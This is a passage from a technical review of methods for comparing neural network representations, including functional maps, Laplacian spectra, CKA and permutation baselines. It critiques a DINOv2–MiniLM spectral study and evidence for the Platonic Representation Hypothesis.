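The thesis covers more datasets and makes the more cautious claim that the method is highly effective with ten anchors. With five or ten anchors, adding a functional map worked better on every dataset than fitting a rotation directly. It was still better at 250 anchors on the image datasets CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB (the bird photographs), though the plain rotation caught up on CIFAR-100 at 500. On handwritten digits and news articles, the plain rotation did as well or better from 50 anchors upwards. Maiorca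 attributes the lost advantage to the limited number of eigenvectors, which restricts how much detail the map can carry. The right number is still hard to find without extensive experiments.

Stitching also worked well with class labels instead of anchors. But labels are a partial correspondence because they identify which groups of items match, which is the information a classifier needs.

Maiorca also cites a warning by Smith and colleagues (2025) that successful stitching doesn't necessarily mean two representations are similar. A ten-class classifier can work after stitching as long as the ten groups land in the right places, even if the two models arrange the items within each group very differently.

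### Close eigenvalues and unstable eigenvectors

A diagonal C is good evidence that two models agree, but nearly identical models can also produce a C that is far from diagonal. For example, in the ring of four items with nearly equal edges, suppose one model gives cat–dog and car–bus weight 1 and the other two edges weight 0.99, and the second model reverses these weights. Each edge differs by only about 1 percent between the models, but C swaps the second and third modes because their eigenvalues, 0.995 and 1.005, are close enough for this change to reverse their order.

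Noise usually mixes modes instead of swapping them completely. Suppose that it couples two modes with strength ε, and that their eigenvalues differ by g. The new eigenvectors are the old ones rotated within their common plane by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε/g.

If ε is 0.001 and g is 0.1, the eigenvectors rotate by 0.6 degrees. If g is also 0.001, they rotate by 32 degrees, although neither eigenvalue changes by more than 0.001. Eigenvalues are therefore much more stable than individual eigenvectors. In a real comparison, 50 eigenvalues between 0.4 and 0.7 would be 0.006 apart on average, so many neighbouring eigenvectors could mix.

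The commutativity error handles this well, because it gives little weight to mixing between close eigenvalues. For the nearly equal rings the error is 0.0002, compared with 6.6 for the models that pair the items differently.

### Principal angles and their chance level

Another solution is to compare groups of eigenvectors by the subspaces they span. A group of m eigenvectors spans an m-dimensional subspace, which contains all their linear combinations. Rotating the eigenvectors among themselves doesn't change this subspace.

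Principal angles describe how two such subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any pattern in one subspace and any pattern in the other. The second is the smallest angle between patterns at right angles to the first pair, and so on up to m angles. An angle of 0 means that the subspaces share a pattern, and if all m angles are 90 degrees, the subspaces are orthogonal. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of the part of C that relates the two groups. The overlap is the mean squared cosine, which equals the sum of the squared entries of that part, divided by m.

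For the nearly equal rings, the second and third modes together span the same subspace in both models, so both angles are 0 degrees and the overlap is 1. For the two models that pair the items differently, the subspaces spanned by these modes share only one pattern, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the overlap is 0.5.

This overlap of 0.5 is below chance. The average overlap between two random m-dimensional subspaces among N items is m/N. A random subspace has no preferred direction, so it captures on average a fraction m/N of the squared length of any fixed pattern, including each of the m patterns in the other subspace. Once we remove the constant pattern, which all models share, N − 1 dimensions remain and the chance level is m/(N − 1). For two modes among four items, the chance level is therefore 0.67.

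With 50 modes and 1,000 items, the chance level is about 0.05, so an overlap of 0.3 would be six times what we would expect from unrelated models. The smallest angle needs a separate baseline because it comes from the best match among all possible mixtures of the modes. Its cosine is about 0.44 for random subspaces of this size, so reporting only the best-aligned pattern would make unrelated models look similar.

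The subspaces themselves are stable only if a clear gap separates the last eigenvalue inside the group from the first outside it. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, noise can tilt a subspace by an angle whose sine is at most proportional to the size of the noise divided by this gap. Cutting the list of eigenvalues at a round number such as 50 may leave almost no gap, so it is better to cut where they jump, or to check several cut-offs.

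### CKA at several diffusion times

CKA keeps the correspondence and avoids the problem of unstable eigenvectors by weighting every pair of modes by their eigenvalues. Khandait and Gerken raise these eigenvalues to a power t, the number of diffusion steps. If the centred similarity tables have the eigenvalues αᵢ and βⱼ and the eigenvectors pᵢ and qⱼ, their multi-scale CKA is

Σ αᵢᵗ βⱼᵗ (pᵢ · qⱼ)² / √(Σ αᵢ²ᵗ · Σ βⱼ²ᵗ).

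Two modes with nearly equal eigenvalues get nearly equal weights, so mixing them hardly changes the result. For the two four-item models, the score falls from 0.06 with ordinary CKA to 1/257, or about 0.004, at t = 2, because the only non-constant pattern they share is fine-grained.

The table shows results from the accuracy and output tests in *ReSi*. Alternating-diffusion CKA multiplies the random-walk matrices of several layers before the comparison, while the other measures use a single layer.

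| Test and model | IMD | CKA | Multi-scale CKA | Alternating-diffusion CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Outputs, BERT | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy, ResNet-101 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy, VGG-11 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
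| Accuracy, VGG-19 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.10 |

Multi-scale CKA scores highest for the two ResNets, but it beats ordinary CKA by only 0.02, which is negligible for 45 pairs from ten networks. It does no better than CKA on the other six rows. Changing the diffusion time therefore added little once the measure kept the correspondence.

The larger gains come from combining layers. These gains are somewhat inflated, because for the language models Khandait and Gerken chose the layers that worked best for each test. The number of layers that can be combined is also limited, because multiplying many random-walk matrices produces a walk whose end point barely depends on its starting point.

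### Neighbour graphs with matched items

A measure can also use a neighbour graph and keep the correspondence. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) replaces CKA's table of all pairwise similarities with one that is non-zero only for each item's nearest neighbours. It scales the weights so that every row has the same total, then compares the two representations' tables entry by entry.

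One test of lost correspondence compared two clouds of points drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, with no relationship between paired points. CKA tended to rise with the number of dimensions, even though the paired points were unrelated. The neighbour-based measure was less affected by the number of dimensions and varied little with the number of neighbours.

On the image models in *ReSi*, the neighbour-based measure had the best average rank of the measures compared. Ordinary CKA was best for language models, and measures that focus on close neighbours did about equally well for graph networks. A simpler version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours often did just as well or better. These results suggest that neighbour graphs keep enough information to compare image models well when the items are matched.

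### The spectral-ratio distance

*Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* compares how two networks stretch the space around the same input. Small changes to an input, such as turning an object or brightening a picture, move its embedding by some amount. The matrix G = JᵀJ records these amounts, where J holds the rates at which the embedding changes in each input direction. For two networks with matrices G and G′, the method solves Gx = λG′x. Each λ is the squared ratio of the two networks' stretching in a direction x, and the spectral-ratio distance is

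1 − √(λ_min / λ_max).

The full measure, metric similarity analysis, averages this distance over the inputs. It uses eigenvalues but keeps the correspondence, because G and G′ refer to the same input and directions. Suppose one network stretches rotation twice as much as brightness, and another does the opposite. G and G′ each have eigenvalues in the ratio 4 to 1, so comparing their eigenvalues would show no difference. But the values of λ are 4 and 1/4, and the spectral-ratio distance is 0.75.

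In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to classify points on a two-dimensional surface. Networks with small initial weights learned features of the task, while those with large initial weights stayed close to their random starting point. The two kinds were almost identical under Procrustes, but under metric similarity analysis they were much less similar than networks of the same kind with different seeds. Metric similarity analysis detected that the networks with small initial weights had stretched the surface near the class boundaries and gathered the points around the class centres.

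The measure requires access to the network itself, not just a set of embeddings, and a good description of the surface on which the inputs lie. Both networks must also take inputs from the same surface, so the measure can't directly compare a model that takes photographs with one that takes captions, even if we know which caption belongs to which photograph. Principal angles and CKA need only the list of matching pairs.

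## A vision model and a language model: DINOv2 and MiniLM

The vision model in Sarkar's study is DINOv2 (the ViT-B/14 version), which learned from images without labels. The language model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM), a small model that turns a sentence into a single vector. Neither model saw images paired with text during training.

The items are 1,000 photographs from the test part of Flickr30k, where each photograph has five English captions. Sarkar averages the embeddings of the five captions, so each photograph has one DINOv2 vector and one MiniLM vector. Both graphs use k = 15, and the comparison uses 50 eigenvalues and eigenvectors from each. Sarkar chose the anchors at random, using a single seed.

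### The measurements and Sarkar's interpretation

Sarkar uses the normalised spectral distance δ to compare the eigenvalues, and two measures of a functional map C, fitted from 50 anchors, to compare the eigenvectors. The diagonal dominance of mode i is Cᵢᵢ² / Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ², the diagonal entry's share of the sum of squares in row i. The orthogonality error is ‖CᵀC − I‖ / 50, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

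| Measure | DINOv2 and MiniLM | Typical for nearly isometric 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised spectral distance | 0.043 | below 0.01 |
| Mean diagonal dominance | below 0.05 | above 0.7 |
| Orthogonality error | 70.15 | below 0.1 |

The 50 eigenvalues run from 0.032 to 0.662 for DINOv2 and from 0.030 to 0.655 for MiniLM.

Sarkar concludes that the two models have similar complexity but different orientation, and calls this the "spectral complexity-orientation gap". On this view, both models capture about the same number of directions of variation at each scale, but the directions are completely different. Sarkar also counts the similar eigenvalues as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models trained on different data converge on a shared representation of the world.

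Besides the caveats about sampling error and the shared k-NN construction, Sarkar warns that other values of k or other bandwidth rules could change the results, having tried only one of each. The paper also notes that it covers only one vision model and two language models. The second language model, all-mpnet-base-v2, appears only in the retrieval tests, so the claim about similar spectra rests on a single pair of models.

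### A distance of 0.043 without a baseline

The eigenvalue ranges rule out two possible problems with the distance. The smallest retained eigenvalues are well above 0, so both graphs are connected and no extra zero eigenvalues have shifted the lists. The largest retained eigenvalues differ by only about 1 percent, so dividing by them does not hide a difference in overall scale.

Without the division, a distance of 0.043 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.028 between matching eigenvalues. Neighbouring eigenvalues in each list are about 0.013 apart on average, so the typical difference is about two places in the list. The two lists are fairly close, but the distance of 0.043 is still more than four times what Sarkar gives as typical for nearly isometric shapes.

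We can't tell whether 0.043 is unusually small, because Sarkar didn't measure any unrelated pair. Unrelated random graphs with 15 neighbours per item also have nearly identical spectra, but their lowest non-zero eigenvalues are about 0.5, compared with 0.03 here. Both models' graphs clearly have weakly connected groups, but we don't know how similar the spectra of two unrelated but equally clustered datasets would be.

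We could compare DINOv2's spectrum for these photographs with MiniLM's spectrum for 1,000 sentences about other subjects. If the distance between them were also about 0.04, the published value would not be evidence of convergence. Running DINOv2 on several other sets of 1,000 photographs would show how much the distance varies from sampling alone. Shuffling the captions would not work as a baseline because it leaves the spectrum unchanged.

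### Differences among the lowest eigenvalues

Sarkar reports that the ratio between the two models' eigenvalues reaches 1.3 among roughly the first ten, which describe the coarsest structure, and settles near 1 after that. Sarkar concludes that the coarsest structure varies most between the two models.

The distance formula gives these differences little weight. For an eigenvalue of 0.03, a 30 percent gap changes the normalised value by about 0.014, which adds about 0.0002 to a sum of squares that totals 0.092 over all 50 eigenvalues. At an eigenvalue of 0.3, the same percentage gap would add a hundred times as much. The first eigenvalues differ by only about 7 percent, so the 30 percent gap must come a little later in the list and add somewhat more than 0.0002. A logarithmic distance would be a useful check, since the claim that two models divide the world in similar ways is mainly about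 coarse structure.

The shape of the spectra also makes them hard to interpret as measurements of intrinsic dimension. In both lists, the last eigenvalue is more than 20 times the first. If Weyl's law held from the first eigenvalue, a rise that steep over 50 eigenvalues would imply a surface of only two or three dimensions, far below the usual estimates for language models. More likely, the photographs fall into weakly connected groups, which make the first few eigenvalues small. Similar spectra would then mean that the two graphs have a similar number of groups, separated to a similar degree. This could happen because both models processed the same 1,000 scenes, even if they grouped the scenes differently.

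### Spectral distance and CKA

Sarkar describes the similar spectra as "a stronger statement than high CKA alone", because two models can have a high CKA and different spectra. This can happen if both models separate the photographs into the same two distant groups, but within each group one model arranges them along a line and the other scatters them in 20 dimensions. The distance between the groups dominates CKA, which will be close to 1. The neighbour graphs depend on the arrangement within the groups, so their spectra will differ.

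But two models can also have identical spectra and a low CKA, like the two models that pair cat, dog, car and bus differently, so neither result implies the other.

An experiment on real models shows how much CKA depends on the pairing. In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) compared DINOv2 with the language model All-Roberta-large-v1 on 5,000 captioned photographs. They then shuffled some of the captions so that they no longer matched their images.

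| Share of items shuffled | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.01 |

The Laplacian spectra would be the same in every row. The drop from 0.72 to 0.01 shows that the two models agree about particular photographs, which no spectral distance could detect.

Maniparambil and colleagues also tested a pair very close to Sarkar's, a smaller DINOv2 with an earlier version of MiniLM, and found a CKA of 0.644. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models' representations vary along completely different axes, because CKA is high only if the main directions of the two similarity tables overlap item by item. Those directions are not Laplacian eigenvectors, though, so the functional map has to be checked separately.

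### The largest possible orthogonality error

Sarkar knows the correct caption for all 1,000 photographs, so Sarkar doesn't need to estimate C from anchors. In matrix form, Fumero and colleagues' exact map is C = VᵀU, where the columns of U are DINOv2's 50 eigenvectors and the columns of V are MiniLM's.

This map has a maximum orthogonality error. The following calculation is not in Sarkar's paper.

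1. Take any list of 50 coefficients with length 1. Multiplying it by U gives a pattern over the photographs that also has length 1, because the columns of U have unit length and are at right angles.
2. Multiplying this pattern by Vᵀ projects it onto the space that MiniLM's eigenvectors span. A projection can shorten a pattern but can't lengthen it.
3. The singular values of C, which are the factors by which it stretches patterns, therefore lie between 0 and 1.
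4. The eigenvalues of CᵀC − I then lie between −1 and 0. There are 50 of them, so ‖CᵀC − I‖ is at most √50, and the error is at most √50/50, or 0.14.

The bound holds for any two models and any one-to-one pairing of their items. Two models with unrelated eigenvectors would have an error of about 0.13. If half of the 50 modes matched perfectly and the other half had no counterpart, the error would be 0.10. Sarkar's value of 70.15 is about 500 times the maximum, so it can't describe the true relationship between DINOv2 and MiniLM.

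For the error to reach 70.15, the map fitted from 50 anchors must stretch at least one pattern by a factor between 22 and 59. Its squared entries must sum to at least 3,500, while those of an exact map sum to at most 50. Sarkar also notes that the large entries form horizontal bands around rows 15 and 30, and infers that many visual modes map to the same few textual ones. But the squared entries in each row of an exact map sum to at most 1, so the bands may also come from the fit.

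The settings make an unstable fit likely. Fifty anchors with 50 coefficients each provide 2,500 equations, and C has 2,500 unknown entries. Least-squares fits tend to be least stable when these numbers are equal, because the fit can match the noise exactly instead of averaging it out. Sarkar adds a penalty on large entries, but its weight is only 0.001.

The usual refinement step would have hidden the problem because, in Sarkar's retrieval experiments, it replaces C with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which has an orthogonality error of 0 for any two models. The value of 70.15 must therefore come from the map before refinement.

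A test without refinement also suggests that the map is overstretched. Sarkar varied the number of modes with 50 anchors and measured how often the best match was correct. As the number of modes increased from 10 to 100, accuracy in finding the caption for an image rose from 0.7 to 3.3 percent. Accuracy in finding the image for a caption fell from 0.6 percent at 10 modes to 0.1 percent or less from 20 modes on, no better than chance.

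Sarkar suspects that finer modes add noise specific to one kind of data. A badly scaled map would have the same effect. The method matches each caption to the image whose mapped coordinates are closest to the caption's. If the map makes the image vectors far too long, the shortest ones will be closest to almost any caption, so nearly all captions retrieve the same few images. Searching from image to caption avoids this because it compares one image vector with all the captions. After refinement, with 100 anchors, the two directions are nearly equal, at 2.2 and 1.9 percent.

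Computing VᵀU from the existing data would settle the matter and takes a single matrix multiplication.

### Diagonal dominance and its chance level

If the entries in each row of C were random, the diagonal entry would hold 1/50 of the row's total on average, so chance diagonal dominance is 0.02. Sarkar reports a mean below 0.05, with no mode reaching 0.2. That mean could be at chance or more than twice chance, and it comes from the same unstable fit.

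Even an exact map between two similar models could have low diagonal dominance, because neighbouring eigenvectors mix easily when their eigenvalues are only 0.013 apart on average. The reference value of 0.7 comes from three-dimensional shapes and may be unattainable for a cloud of 1,000 points in a high-dimensional space.

A pair of models that we expect to be similar would be a fairer reference. Sarkar fitted a functional map between the two language models, MiniLM and mpnet, to test whether maps can be chained, but doesn't report the map's diagonal dominance. We could also compare MiniLM with itself, using one caption per photograph for the first graph and a different caption for the second. Principal angles would also help. The paper lists the commutativity error as a further diagnostic but gives no value for it.

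### Shared information in the eigenvectors

Other experiments suggest that the leading eigenvectors of vision and language models do share information. In *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data*, Yacobi, Talmon and colleagues (2025) computed these eigenvectors separately for images and captions, using neural networks that can also handle new items. They then aligned the two sets with CCA on a few known pairs, and another network adjusted the aligned sets to make their distributions similar. In a two-dimensional version of the aligned space, matching images and captions were consistently closer together than mismatched ones.

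The later paper *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) tested this method, called SUE, on models very close to Sarkar's. It used a smaller DINOv2, the same MiniLM and the same dataset, Flickr30k, with 500 known pairs. SUE ranked the right caption first for 7.8 percent of 400 new images and in the top ten for 37.5 percent, compared with 0.25 and 2.5 percent by chance.

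Results this far above chance would be very unlikely if the eigenvectors were unrelated. Sarkar's own test without anchors gives weaker evidence that they are related. Using only heat-based descriptors, it matched 7 of the 1,000 photographs to the right caption, compared with about one expected by chance. SUE lets each image mode correspond to a mixture of caption modes, while diagonal dominance measures how closely the modes match one-to-one. The two results are compatible if the models share part of the space spanned by their leading eigenvectors but divide it into different individual modes.

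### Retrieval and the scoring of anchors

Sarkar's other evidence against spectral alignment is that functional maps match images with captions poorly. The main alternative is Procrustes, the best-fitting rotation, which here uses only 384 of DINOv2's 768 coordinates so that both sets of vectors have the same number of coordinates. The table shows how often each method ranked the right caption first for an image.

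| Anchors | Functional map | Similarities to the anchors | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| 500 | 4.3% | 26.6% | 55.5% |

With 500 anchors, Procrustes is nearly 13 times as accurate as the functional map. Sarkar's explanation is that the functional map keeps only 50 to 100 modes, which may leave out much of the information that links images to captions.

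However, the test appears to include the anchors. Sarkar scores retrieval over all 1,000 pairs and doesn't mention leaving any out. The figure of 55.5 percent for 500 anchors confirms this, since it would mean 277.5 correct photographs if only the other 500 had counted.

This matters because Procrustes has already used the correct matches for the anchors. A rotation in 384 dimensions has more than 73,000 free parameters, enough to bring a small set of anchors very close to their partners. The Procrustes scores also closely follow the anchors' share of the data. The next table shows what the accuracy on the other photographs would be if Procrustes had matched every anchor correctly.

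| Anchors | Share of all photographs | Procrustes score | Implied accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 50% | 55.5% | 11.0% |

The scores for finding an image from its caption follow the same pattern, at 2.0, 10.8 and 54.4 percent. When there are 500 anchors, they outnumber the dimensions, so Procrustes may fail to match some of them. If it matched 450 of the 500, its accuracy on the rest would be 21 percent.

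The functional map has much less freedom to memorise anchors. Suppose the functional map did equally well on anchors and other photographs, and Procrustes matched every anchor correctly. The two methods would then be about level at 100 anchors (2.2 against 2.3 percent). At 500, Procrustes would be two to three times as accurate instead of 13 times.

One of Sarkar's baselines, CCA applied directly to the embeddings, doesn't fit this account. It scored 0.1 percent with 100 anchors. With fewer anchors than dimensions, CCA should match its own anchors almost perfectly, so including them in the test should have raised its score to at least 10 percent. The percentages show that the test included anchors, so the more likely explanation is that the study ran CCA incorrectly.

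Kordes and Dorent's experiment is the closest there is to a replication of the retrieval test, and it excluded the anchors. It did not measure spectral distances. Their simplest method trained one linear layer per model on the 500 pairs alone and ranked the right caption first for 22 percent of images. Their best method, which also used about 29,000 unpaired images and captions, reached 36.6 percent. Both methods ranked only 400 candidates, which is easier than ranking Sarkar's 1,000.

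When finding images from captions, their best method put the right image in the first ten 79.4 percent of the time, and Sarkar's Procrustes did so 78.0 percent of the time. But Procrustes put the right image first far more often, 54.4 percent of the time against 36.1. A test in which half the items were memorised anchors would produce this kind of lead in first-place matches. The comparison isn't exact, because Sarkar used a larger DINOv2 and averaged five captions per photograph, which probably makes matching easier.

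Kordes and Dorent's results do support Sarkar's ranking of the methods. SUE's 7.8 percent is well below the 22 percent for the simple linear layers, even though SUE also used the unpaired data. Leading eigenvectors therefore seem to be a poor basis for matching individual images and captions, even when the test excludes anchors. Measuring how much worse functional maps are than Procrustes would require repeating Sarkar's test with the anchors removed from both queries and candidates, and with several random choices of anchors.

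## Chance baselines and the claim that models converge

Sarkar counts the small spectral distance between DINOv2 and MiniLM as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper of that name that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Photographs and sentences are both partial records of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should come to treat the same things as similar. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

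### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues mainly measured similarity with a form of neighbour overlap, the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They compared 78 vision models on photographs of places, and the models that did well on more vision tasks were more similar to one another. They also compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the vision models.

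The cross-modal scores reach only 0.16, so the two models share an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours. The score is far above chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it shows strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

They also offer a mathematical argument for convergence. If every observation preserved all the information about the event behind it, models that learn which observations tend to occur together would arrive at the same table of similarities from images as from text. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, so the argument does not strictly apply to them. Consistent with this, more detailed captions increased the measured alignment.

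All of these comparisons use matched items, and the hypothesis predicts that similarity rises as models improve. A single Laplacian distance between two models does not use matched items and cannot show a trend.

### How model size raises similarity scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of a rise in similarity scores with model size can appear even if the models aren't converging. Larger models usually have more dimensions and more layers, and both raise the scores.

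CKA compares every coordinate in one model with every coordinate in the other. With a finite number of items n, even unrelated coordinates correlate slightly by chance, and CKA squares these correlations before adding them up, so they can't cancel out. The resulting chance score is of order d/n for models with d dimensions each. For independent point clouds that spread equally in every direction, the usual estimate of CKA is close to d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 at 768 dimensions and 0.80 at 4,096.

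Real embeddings spread mostly along a few directions, so their chance level can be much lower. For example, when Maniparambil and colleagues shuffled all their captions, CKA fell to 0.01. But Gröger and colleagues found the same dependence on width in trained vision models. Across pairs from two model families, tested on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to beat chance correlated at 0.88 with the pair's total number of dimensions.

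If two models are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of items. This is the chance level of neighbour overlap, and it does not depend on the number of dimensions. For ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is 0.0098.

Depth raises the score expected by chance because researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is above their average, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. The increase is slow, at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but it adds to the effect of width.

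### The permutation test

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level for each pair of models by breaking the match between their items.

1. Compute the score s with the items correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the items in one model at random and recompute the score. Repeat this K times, usually 200 to 500.
3. Sort the true score and the shuffled scores together, and take the one 95 percent of the way up the list as the threshold c.
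4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c) as the calibrated score, or 0 if s is below c.
5. For the p-value, count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1, and divide by K + 1.

If the score is the maximum over many pairs of layers, the test must apply each shuffle to every layer of the model and then recompute the maximum. The shuffled scores then include the increase that comes from picking the highest-scoring pair.

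For example, if CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.45, the calibrated score is 0.27. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs.

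| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trend in the global measures weakens sharply but remains above zero, at 0.45. The trend in neighbour overlap, on which Huh and colleagues mainly relied, is almost unchanged. All 204 pairs remain significantly similar on both kinds of measure, but the global measures lose most of their evidence that better models are more alike.

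Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA sensitive to the exact distances between very close items. Its raw scores were near 1, but after calibration the scores for most pairs were indistinguishable from chance. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more similar in which items are near one another, but not in how near those items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

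They call the global measures "spectral", meaning CKA and CCA, which depend on the spectra of covariance or similarity matrices. They did not test Laplacian eigenvalues, so their finding that spectral convergence largely disappears is not evidence for or against a result like Sarkar's.

Agreement about neighbours also doesn't imply that the Laplacian spectra are similar. Suppose two unweighted graphs of 1,000 items, with 15 neighbours per item, share 16 percent of their edges. By the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, the squared differences between their eigenvalues add up to at most 112. But for fifty pairs of eigenvalues between 0 and 1, that sum can't exceed 50 anyway, so the inequality doesn't constrain them further.

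### Newer models and better captions

The trend may depend on the models and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it does not extend to recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models against DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The correlation between alignment and scores on a broad knowledge test was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with long captions written by people. It was 0.59 after a language model cut the long captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' content seems to matter more than their length.

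Herbst and colleagues also compared the cross-modal scores with scores for other kinds of model pair. On two datasets with good captions, separately trained vision and language models had a neighbour overlap above 0.3. This was higher than the overlap for CLIP, which is explicitly trained to match images with text, but well below the overlap of about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Such comparisons make a score easier to interpret than a chance level alone does. The equivalent for Sarkar's distance would be the distance between two vision models, or between MiniLM and mpnet.

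### Shared relations and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbour overlap with CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how similar they are. To separate these differences, the paper measures relations and distances at both the local and global scales.

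The global measure of relations uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Building the tree involves going through the possible links from shortest to longest and keeping each one that joins two groups not yet connected. For n items, the tree has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees, and unrelated models would score about 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,024 items.

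To include distances in the score, they rescale each model's distances to a common unit. Each shared link or neighbour then counts for exp(−|log a − log b|/τ) instead of 1, where a and b are the rescaled distances in the two models. A smaller τ penalises differences between a and b more heavily. The table gives the results for 204 pairs of models, again using the 1,024 Wikipedia images and the permutation test. Alignment is shown relative to the score without distances.

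| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Alignment left, neighbours | Alignment left, tree | Significant pairs, neighbours | Significant pairs, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% | 204 | 204 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | about 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
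| 0.0001 | about 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

Most of the fall in alignment is automatic, because a smaller τ reduces every score. The trend with model size is more informative. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour alignment was 0.91 when distances were ignored, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.29 at the strictest setting. For the tree, the corresponding values were 0.77, 0.65 and 0.13. The results for vision model size followed a similar pattern, as did a test with 143 pairs of video and language models. You et al. conclude that relations converge at both scales and that distances converge much less.

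The evidence about distances is stronger than the evidence about global structure. The link between an item and its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, and such links make up at least half of the tree. The tree score therefore partly repeats neighbour overlap, which helps explain why the two have a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. A measure that ignored nearest-neighbour links would better test whether global structure also agrees.

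The distinction between neighbour relations and distances affects the choice of edge weights in Laplacian methods. An unweighted neighbour graph, like IMD's, records only which points are neighbours, while Sarkar's weights also depend on distances. If distances are less similar across models than neighbour relations are, the models' unweighted graphs may be more alike than their weighted ones.

### Shuffling and Laplacian distances

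The permutation test cannot calibrate a distance between Laplacian spectra. Shuffling the items only relabels the graph, so its eigenvalues stay the same. If we use the negative of the distance as the score, so that higher means more similar, all 500 shuffled scores equal the true one. The threshold therefore equals the true score, and the p-value is 501/501, or 1. The result is the same for two unrelated models, for DINOv2 and MiniLM, and for a model compared with itself.

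The test is working correctly here. Its null hypothesis is that the matching of items carries no information beyond the shape of each cloud, and a Laplacian distance depends only on those shapes. The distance is therefore no evidence that the two models relate the same items in the same way. This also applies to IMD and LES, although their estimates may vary slightly between shuffles because of numerical noise from approximating the spectrum.

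### Baselines for overall shape

A Laplacian distance can still support the weaker claim that two clouds have a similar overall shape. Testing that claim requires controls that change the shape, and different controls rule out different explanations.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Evidence of similar shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clouds with the same covariance | Number of items, dimensions, spread in each direction | Clusters and curvature | The models are closer to each other than to their own Gaussian copies |
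| Untrained networks | Items and architecture | Learning | The trained models are closer to each other than to their untrained versions |
| Unrelated items | Both trained models | Shared content | Distances are smaller when both models process the same scenes |
| Rewired graphs | Each item's number of neighbours | Groups of items | The original graphs are closer to each other than to their rewired copies |
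| Repeated samples, with varied k and N | Both models and the source of the items | Reliance on one sample and one graph | The models are about as close as two samples from one model, for every reasonable k and N |

Few, if any, published studies appear to apply these controls to the Laplacian spectra of learned embeddings. IMD's normalisation by a random graph is a partial precedent, but it corrects each heat trace separately and does not give the expected distance between unrelated models.

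#### Gaussian clouds and rewired graphs

The table compares each model with its own control because two controls can be almost identical, which makes the distance between them a misleading baseline for the distance between two models. Random graphs with 15 neighbours per item, for example, have such similar spectra that DINOv2 and MiniLM would look less similar than chance by that baseline. Yet each model is much further from a random graph than from the other model. After division by the largest of them, the lowest 50 non-zero eigenvalues run from about 0.86 to 1 in a random graph and from about 0.05 to 1 in both models.

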